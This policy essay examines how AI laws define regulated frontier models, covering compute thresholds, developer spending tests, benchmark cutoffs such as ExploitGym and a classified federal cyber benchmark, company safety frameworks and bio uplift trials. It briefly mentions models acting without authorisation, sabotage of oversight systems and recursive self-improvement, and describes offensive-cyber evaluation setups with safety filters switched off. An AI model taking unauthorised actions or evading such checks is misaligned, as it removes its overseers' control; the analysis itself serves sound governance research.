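The American export limits on supercomputers show how hard it is to keep a computing threshold up to date. Officials set the limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under rules from January 1996, a company needed a licence to sell any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in a country such as China or Russia, or any machine above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer there.

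Within a few years, ordinary products were approaching these limits. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as so fast that the US government classified it as a weapon. President Clinton raised the limits repeatedly, to 85,000 MTOPS by January 2001, and President Bush raised them to 190,000 a year later. For a civilian buyer in China, the limit had grown 27-fold in six years. Congress had slowed the process with a 1997 law that made the president wait 180 days after notifying it before a higher limit could take effect, a long delay when chips double in speed every couple of years.

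Raising the limit kept desktop computers out of the category, but buyers could still get around the controls by linking many cheap, uncontrolled machines into a cluster that performed like a supercomputer. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the controls were ineffective for this reason and that MTOPS was no longer a valid basis for them. The Department of Commerce replaced MTOPS in 2006.

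AI thresholds have both problems. The compute threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow, and training compute becomes a poor measure of capability as capability comes from other sources. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a problem much like that of clusters when they ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

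An outdated AI threshold does less harm to each company it covers by mistake than an outdated export threshold, because the export rules could block a sale, while the AI thresholds mostly determine which models belong to the regulated class.

### Raising the number

The simplest remedy is to change the compute threshold. The European Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. California's yearly review, by contrast, can only lead to advice for the legislature. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition, according to a State Assembly analysis.

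The Institute for Law & AI argues that every threshold will become obsolete, so legislators should make definitions quick and easy to update from the start. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law copying California's procedure would need a further act of Congress for each change, which can take years. But the European route gives companies less certainty, and a regulator under pressure from industry can loosen the rule without a vote.

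It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise with the largest training runs, which have doubled in compute about every six months, while one meant to cover every model above some fixed level of danger has to fall as methods improve. Doubling a threshold of 10^25 every six months would raise it to 1.6 × 10^26 after two years. Halving it every eight months would lower it to 1.25 × 10^24 over the same period, a difference of a factor of 128.

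Raising the compute threshold makes sense only if another rule, such as the European Commission's power to designate models, covers small models that are dangerous. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. Most proposals to update the threshold would raise it, because businesses complain that it covers too many models.

### Comparing models with the current best

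A law could avoid constant revision by defining the category relative to the frontier, for example as every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that such a rule would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 notable models in that range in 2030, though its lowest and highest projections are 3 and 56. A regulator with a small staff could oversee a dozen or so models much more easily than hundreds.

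Developers would find such a rule less predictable. When xAI trained Grok 3 with 4.6 × 10^26 operations, a one-tenth rule would have moved the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25. Heron, at 3.6 × 10^25, would have left the category although nothing about it had changed. Only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list would have remained. The rule also depends on knowing the compute of the largest training run, which companies often keep secret. And one company's enormous but unsuccessful run could release its competitors from their duties.

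The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk instead of training compute, with a regular process for updating it. This would solve the problem of efficient small models if the capability tests were good enough.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies to a company once it finds a dangerous capability, the company has a reason not to look for one. They add that some dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that regulators need information from developers before anyone knows which properties to worry about. Their objection is strongest when companies run the tests themselves, and weaker when a government body runs them and uses a simple proxy such as compute to decide which models to test.

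### Removing models that regulators understand

Another approach is to let models leave the category once regulators know them well, as the Toxic Substances Control Act does with chemicals. A manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Once the agency has reviewed the chemical and production has started, the agency adds it to an official list, and other companies can make it without repeating the process. If someone later proposes a significantly different use, the agency can require a new notification.

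A similar rule for AI might stop covering a model after a year of wide use without serious incidents, and cover it again if its developer gave it new tools or much more compute to use when answering. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, and regulators could concentrate on the ones that might surprise them.

Chemicals law also shows a risk in this approach, because something can be familiar without being safe. When the official list began in the 1970s, it included tens of thousands of substances already in use, asbestos among them, and most had never had a safety review. The gap between familiarity and safety may be larger for AI, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model. A release decision would also be almost irreversible for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies. The approach seems workable for old, thoroughly tested models that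 perform far below the current best, but those models also cause regulators the least trouble.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose classifying companies instead of models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare it with American financial regulation, where many duties depend on the size of the institution because the products change too fast. They estimated in July 2025 that only five to ten American companies were producing frontier systems.

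Their main argument is that some serious risks don't come from any single model, so a rule about individual models could miss them. A company might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that would let a foreign government build its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage the systems that check models for dangerous behaviour. Or a company might combine a capable model that knows little about pathogens with a weaker one that knows a lot.

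They also think that compute will become harder to define. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to discover a better training method, then uses that method to train a new model with compute below the threshold. It is unclear whether the new model should count. It is also unclear whether all the compute used to run a model becomes training compute if the model keeps learning after release. Legislators could settle these questions, but states with the same threshold might settle them differently. A company's spending is easier for a generalist to follow, and it includes the cost of experiments that official compute totals leave out. OpenAI would have been far above a $1 billion spending threshold in both 2024 and 2025, even though its 2025 flagship used less training compute than the model before it.

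Thresholds based on the developer miss a small company with an efficient method, however capable its model is. The Institute for Law & AI therefore prefers, at least for now, to use compute in combination with other measures. It considers compute a clearer and more verifiable sign of the risk that the law is meant to address.

*More on SB 53*, a commentary on California's law, objects that the law's $500 million threshold applies to a company's entire revenue, not just its revenue from AI, so two competitors that do the same work can face different costs. It also objects that a fixed threshold gives a company just below it a reason not to grow. A threshold based on AI spending would address the first objection but not the second.

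California combines the two approaches in a way that protects small companies better than it protects the public. A developer avoids the stricter duties if it is below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. A rule that applied above either threshold would cover efficient models from large companies and very large models from small ones, but it would also cover more harmless models. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar rule for deciding who needs an audit. Meeting any one of several thresholds, including some for specific risks, would be enough, and regulators with enough technical knowledge would grant exemptions quickly. The exemptions would be essential, but few governments have the staff to handle them.

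California still has to work out how its definitions will apply in practice. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study from November (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists which companies the rules should cover among the first design choices the state has to make. Singer and colleagues expect these early choices to shape how California manages AI risks for years.

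## Can a benchmark score define the category?

A law can use a benchmark score to define a regulated category, but whether a model falls in that category then depends on which tasks the evaluators choose, how long the model may work on them and how many attempts count. California came close to adopting such a rule in 2024. The US government adopted one for cyber capability in 2026 and has kept most of the details secret.

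### California's performance clause

The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 offered a performance test as an alternative to its compute threshold. Developers had to judge whether a model could be expected to perform as well on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because the test relied on an expected score rather than a measured one, developers could make this judgment before training, so the usual objection that test results come too late to govern training didn't apply.

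The comparison would have been awkward to make, though. No model had yet been trained with 10^26 operations, so developers would have had to extrapolate the scores of one. The clause also didn't specify which benchmarks to use or how close a score had to be to count as similar.

Because the reference year was fixed, the clause would have covered more models as training methods improved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. Heron's 3.6 × 10^25 operations would have been enough after one year.

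This was the purpose of the performance test, and it may also be why legislators dropped it, though *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* mentions only general complaints about innovation. A model originally qualified if it met either the compute threshold or the performance test. After legislators replaced the performance test with a $100 million cost floor, a model had to meet both the compute threshold and the cost floor.

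Adding a test with "or" can only enlarge a category, while adding one with "and" can only shrink it. For example, the May draft covered a model that performs like a 10^26 model of 2024 but needed only 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The final bill excluded that model, whatever it cost. The May draft also covered a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations after computing had become cheap enough for the run to cost $80 million, and the final bill excluded that model too.

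In 2024 the cost floor made no practical difference, because any training run above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. It would have mattered later. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have adjusted the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost floor.

Under a federal law with a performance clause, an agency would probably want to publish a figure each year for the compute equivalent to 10^26 operations in 2024. A developer could challenge that figure with a better chance of winning than before 2024, when a Supreme Court decision ended the requirement that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress could prevent this by explicitly authorising the agency to set the figure.

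### The classified federal benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

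Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development would be covered. If it would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This is a weak selecting line, since it determines which models the government asks to see but not what their developers must do.

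Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the agencies met their deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the finished framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the White House did not plan to publish it.

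People briefed on those meetings are the only public source for the definition. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework reportedly excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release.

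If this is accurate, a benchmark score is not enough to put a model in the category, because two models with the same score could be treated differently if one developer plans to publish the weights. The exemption seems backwards for security, since nobody can recall an open-weight model and a review could change little after release. However, a voluntary American scheme would probably get little cooperation from the Chinese companies that make many of the strongest open models.

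Even so, the NSA wants broad access to AI models. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late August that the agency's deputy director had not disclosed which companies were taking part.

A developer that disagrees with a designation has few ways to contest it. The order contains no appeal procedure and creates no rights enforceable in court. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn which tasks its model solved or how close it came to the threshold. The company's main protection is that it can refuse to take part. A provider in the EU can't refuse, but it can submit evidence against its classification.

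### What secrecy gains and costs

Developers can't easily train a model for a test that is kept secret. A detailed public test of offensive skills could also show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that models do better on tasks they could have seen in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Older vulnerabilities may have been in the training data, so OpenAI also built a version from vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39%.

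I doubt that familiarity explains the whole drop, because the original benchmark gives partial credit for 16 steps towards taking control of the program, while the newer one appears to count only full success. The newer test also has only 20 vulnerabilities, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. Still, the comparison suggests that evaluators could compromise by building each test from recent material and publishing the tasks afterwards. This would protect the test while it was in use and let outsiders check it later.

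Secrecy prevents outsiders from catching mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, while government agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Their assessments would provide a technical check without revealing the tasks, but would take extra time, and the public would still have to trust assessors chosen by the government.

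The government also seems to be withholding more than it needs to. The tasks lose value if developers can see them, but the number of attempts, the time limit and the treatment of borderline scores could be published without this problem. Campus Technology notes that without access to these rules, smaller developers, customers and researchers can't easily assess whether the agencies treat companies consistently.

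Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies. A few days later, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted the framework published, and noted that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there seems to be no sign of publication since.

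### Measurement error at the cutoff

Every benchmark cutoff, public or secret, has to deal with chance. Suppose a law covers any model that can solve at least half of a certain kind of task. Evaluators give Heron 200 such tasks and it solves 104, a score of 52%. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another, is:

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.035

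A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 45% to 59%. The 50% cutoff is inside that interval, so the test doesn't settle Heron's class. Another 200 tasks of the same kind might well have produced a score below the cutoff. A model with a true success rate of 48% would reach the cutoff in about three out of ten such tests.

On a 200-task benchmark with a 50% cutoff, the 95% confidence interval for a model's score is entirely above the cutoff only if the model solves at least 114 tasks, and entirely below it only if the model solves 86 or fewer. A result from 87 to 113 doesn't show which side of the cutoff the model is on. Evaluators would need about 2,400 tasks to show that a model scoring 52% is above the cutoff.

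The law therefore has to specify how to treat models whose interval includes the cutoff. A rule that covers only models whose whole interval is above the cutoff will miss some capable ones, while a rule that covers every model not shown to be below it will include some harmless ones. The second rule seems better for a selecting line than for a triggering one.

Legislators could avoid the sampling problem by defining the category as the models that solve at least 100 of these 200 tasks. A model's score would still vary between runs, because a language model doesn't give the same answers every time. The law would also be regulating performance on those tasks, which matters only as far as they represent something dangerous.

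The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If 20 of them involve the same piece of software, a model that works well with that software may solve all 20, so the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated value.

### How a cutoff can split a model family

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities are in ordinary programs (520 tasks), V8 (185) and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (193). Earlier benchmarks that tested exploitation had at most 200 tasks.

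In each task, an AI agent receives the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must turn these into a working attack that runs code with unauthorised privileges. It proves success by retrieving a secret string it could not otherwise reach. Another AI system then checks whether the agent used the intended flaw or got in some other way. In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, and the researchers switched off standard security defences.

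| Model | Tasks solved through the intended flaw | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than Claude Opus 4.6 but solved fewer than half as many tasks. With a cutoff of 1%, or nine tasks, the older model would be in the category and its successor would not. A regulator would probably choose a higher cutoff, but the same reversal could happen at any level.

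Opus 4.7's lower score does not show that it is less dangerous than Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. They also ran Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting but Opus 4.7 below its highest, because they had often seen Opus 4.7 stop early. Luck may also have contributed, since the two models differ by only eight tasks. A user who told Opus 4.7 to keep trying might get a very different result.

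A benchmark score depends on elicitation, the effort that evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. When researchers extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. A two-hour test therefore understates the stronger model's ability more, and regulators most need accurate measurements of the stronger models.

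Allowing more attempts can also move a model across a cutoff. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks at the first attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. A 60% cutoff would include the model if four attempts counted, but not if only the first did. Attackers can usually try more than once, which is a reason to count several attempts.

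Safeguards have an even larger effect. Wang and colleagues ran the main tests through OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that remove the usual filters for approved researchers. When they switched the default filters back on for GPT-5.5, it solved nothing, and the filters blocked 88% of its attempts before it had used any tools. A law has to specify whether to test a model without filters, which measures what it could do if someone stole it or got around its protections, or with them, which measures what an ordinary customer can do with it today.

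Whether a model meets the cutoff also depends on which successes count. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret string in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in 120. Mythos Preview retrieved it in 226 and used the intended flaw in 157. With a cutoff of 20%, or 180 tasks, both models are in the category if any successful break-in counts, but neither is if it has to use the intended flaw. Requiring the intended flaw makes sense for comparing models on the same problem. For a law about dangerous capability, I think it is better to count any break-in, since the victim of an attack is no better off if the attacker found a different way in.

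When the researchers repeated the successful attacks with standard protections switched on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. But GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks to Mythos Preview's 12, so a regulator who cared mostly about operating systems would rank GPT-5.5 higher, even though its total was lower.

### Saturation and the choice of test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that saturation had confused an argument about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated, and the gap became clear only on harder ones such as ExploitGym.

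The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be well below 100%. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the benchmark's tasks can be solved in the default setting, because some of the flaws don't allow an attacker to run code. No model could therefore meet a legal cutoff of 75% in that setting. GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4% is about two-thirds of the achievable maximum.

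A fixed cutoff can still classify models after a benchmark is saturated. If the law covers models that score above 50%, a model that scores 100% is clearly covered, even if the test can't separate it from the next one. But once most new models pass, the cutoff no longer narrows the category, and on a saturated benchmark a regulator has no room to raise it.

Replacing the test can change a model's class even if the cutoff stays at 50%, as GPT-6 Astra's results show. The last row comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that tested how well the model could attack current, off-the-shelf products with no planted vulnerability.

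| Test | What the model must do | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in V8, with partial credit | 100% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 88% at the first attempt |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit recent flaws in V8 and Chrome | 39% |
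| FrontierCyber, "Elite" challenges | Attack real products with no suggested route | None solved |

A 50% cutoff would put Astra in the category on the first two tests and outside it on the other three. OpenAI rates the model "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its own framework. Experts who examined the model for OpenAI found that, without its safeguards, Astra could use previously unknown vulnerabilities to run code in hardened browsers. That finding is more relevant to a regulator than any of the percentages, but it would be harder for another laboratory to reproduce.

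Combining several tests makes the result depend less on any one of them. Epoch AI did this with about fifteen cyber benchmarks. A regulator could do the same but would have to decide how to weight the tests, and a company whose model scored just above the cutoff would have good reason to dispute the weights.

### Comparing a model with the best

A relative definition, such as "within a year of the best model", avoids a fixed score but still needs a test that isn't saturated, so that evaluators can measure the best model.

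Using benchmark scores to apply the definition also requires a way to convert scores into time. Epoch AI's combined cyber index can be used for this because it shows how quickly scores have risen since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. That ten-month range is almost as long as the definition's one-year window, so a model that appeared to be nine months behind the leader could easily be more than a year behind.

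Comparing two models adds error because both scores are uncertain. If evaluators give two models about as capable as Heron separate sets of 200 tasks, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for a single score. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the margin for the difference.

Regulators would also have to decide which model is the best. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on a general intelligence index (65.7 to 61.2), but Astra is well ahead on ExploitGym. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so a definition that counted only publicly available models would have excluded it. Some evaluators had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview under the same name, and that version was about as good as GPT-5.5. A regulator who used those results would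 have set the threshold too low.

Similar problems arise when a rule depends on how much better a new model is than the last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the wait as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

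Whether such a wait applied could depend almost entirely on how regulators recognised a much stronger model. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would be a difficult case because the gap between them depends on the benchmark. On the general index, Astra scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. On the test built from recent vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%, a sevenfold increase. However, OpenAI says that a limit on the number of steps held Sol back, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which would make the increase a little over threefold.

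A developer that wanted to avoid the wait would cite the general index, and a worried regulator would cite the exploit test. Unless the law named the tests and the size of the jump in advance, each could choose its measure after seeing the results.

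## How do AI companies decide that a model gives dangerous uplift?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. To decide whether a model has one of these abilities, the companies combine automated tests, expert opinion and sometimes trials of how much the model helps people. The results are often unclear, and in several cases a company has applied the stronger safeguards because it couldn't show that the model lacked the ability.

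### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are badly hurt, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

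The table gives the thresholds in shortened form, close to the companies' wording. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention once connected to equipment | Non-novel weapons: significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Novel weapons: can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale (also covers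 radiological and nuclear weapons) |
| Cyber | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No threshold | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
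| AI research | High: is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automates AI research, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Acceleration: has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

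For biology, none of the companies specifies how much help counts as "meaningful" or "significant". If 20 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous procedure without Heron and 25 in 100 could with it, the developer could not tell from the wording whether Heron had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science or engineering degree. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns much more capable groups, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would have to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, and the weapon would have to be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A company could hardly run a realistic trial to test whether a model meets this threshold.

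The thresholds for AI research are more numerical. Anthropic gives an example in which training compute triples in a year and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean achieving two years' gains in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic can look for such a change in its own output without recruiting participants. Google DeepMind also plans to use evidence of its own progress, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does.

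Anthropic has no cyber threshold, although its Claude Mythos Preview had the highest total in ExploitGym's main comparison. A model that is strong in cyber but weak in biology could therefore cross a threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic.

### What each level triggers

OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, mostly benchmarks that stand in for more expensive studies. For each one, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group then recommends a classification and safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

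A model that reaches High in biology needs strong security against theft and protection against misuse before its release. For cyber, OpenAI also requires protection against the model's own unauthorised actions during large-scale internal use. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that cyber is the only area that triggers safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

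At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

Anthropic requires what it calls ASL-3 protections for models that reach its threshold for non-novel weapons. These include classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security controls. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least this strong to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on early detection. For automated AI research, its plans include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, and outside review of its risk reports.

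Google DeepMind requires an assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, supported by a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe to deploy. It also recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level "2+" for weapons and cyber, level 3 for AI acceleration and level 4 for full automation. The company can accept weaker security if it judges the weaker level adequate, for instance because other developers apply the same level to similar models.

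### What the companies have changed

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. In the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still commits to delaying development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

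Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold in May and the AI-research threshold in July. Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slowed and the overall pace stayed constant. This is because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

In April, Google DeepMind added a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model at this level needs a risk assessment but no safety case. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the revision an improvement overall but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

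OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, removing the "low" and "medium" levels, moving nuclear and radiological risks into a research category and dropping persuasion. In August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would change the framework again to bring its newer safeguards together across training and deployment. It seems not to have published a new version yet. The framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, as OpenAI's separate legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, makes clear.

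### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial tests the claim in the biology thresholds directly. Researchers recruit people with the right level of skill and randomly assign them to two groups. One group has only the internet, and the other also has the model. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, and experts grade the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Assignment is random because volunteers who chose to use the model might also be better at biology or more used to AI.

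The researchers normally give participants a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that the trial measures the model's abilities rather than its safeguards. OpenAI applies the same principle in its capability evaluations.

Suppose 30 people try a task with the internet alone and 6 succeed, while 12 of another 30 succeed with Heron. The success rates are 20% and 40%, so the ratio is 2.0. To find the uncertainty, statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose error is roughly symmetrical. Its standard error is:

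√(1/6 − 1/30 + 1/12 − 1/30) ≈ 0.43

The logarithm of 2.0 is 0.69, and 1.96 standard errors equal 0.84, so the 95% interval for the logarithm runs from −0.15 to 1.53. This corresponds to a ratio of about 0.9 to 4.6, so the trial's result is consistent with both no uplift and more than fourfold uplift.

More participants would help. If the true rates were 20% and 40%, a trial with about 80 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To show that the uplift was also less than threefold, the researchers would need about 130 people in each group, even if the observed rates were exactly 20% and 40%.

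A ratio also depends on how well people do without the model. An increase in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.4% is fourfold, and so is an increase from 20% to 80%, but the second would create many more successful attackers. If 30% of people succeed with the internet alone, no model can give more than about 3.3-fold uplift, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

### The trial behind the Claude Opus 4 decision

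Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and described it in the Claude 4 system card, the technical report published with the models. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had about eight to ten people, and outside graders marked the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average (±13 percentage points). The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (±13 points), about 2.5 times as high. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 42%, about 1.7 times the control group's score.

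These scores measure how good the plans were, not how many people could have carried them out. A plan that earned 63% of the available marks may be no more workable than one that earned 25% if both lack an essential step. The ratio between the scores is also very uncertain, since their margins of error allow for anything from 1.3 to more than 6.

Anthropic considered this result together with other tests and applied its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4. It said it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, although it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It did not announce that Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

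### Trials in the laboratory and at the computer

A trial in a real laboratory should be better evidence than a written plan, because writing a plan is easier than doing the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) reported a trial that ran from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented a complex virology procedure.

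The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core of the procedure. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The trial doesn't show that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The same calculation as before gives a ratio of 0.8, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8. To have a good chance of detecting whether AI doubled a success rate of 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had.

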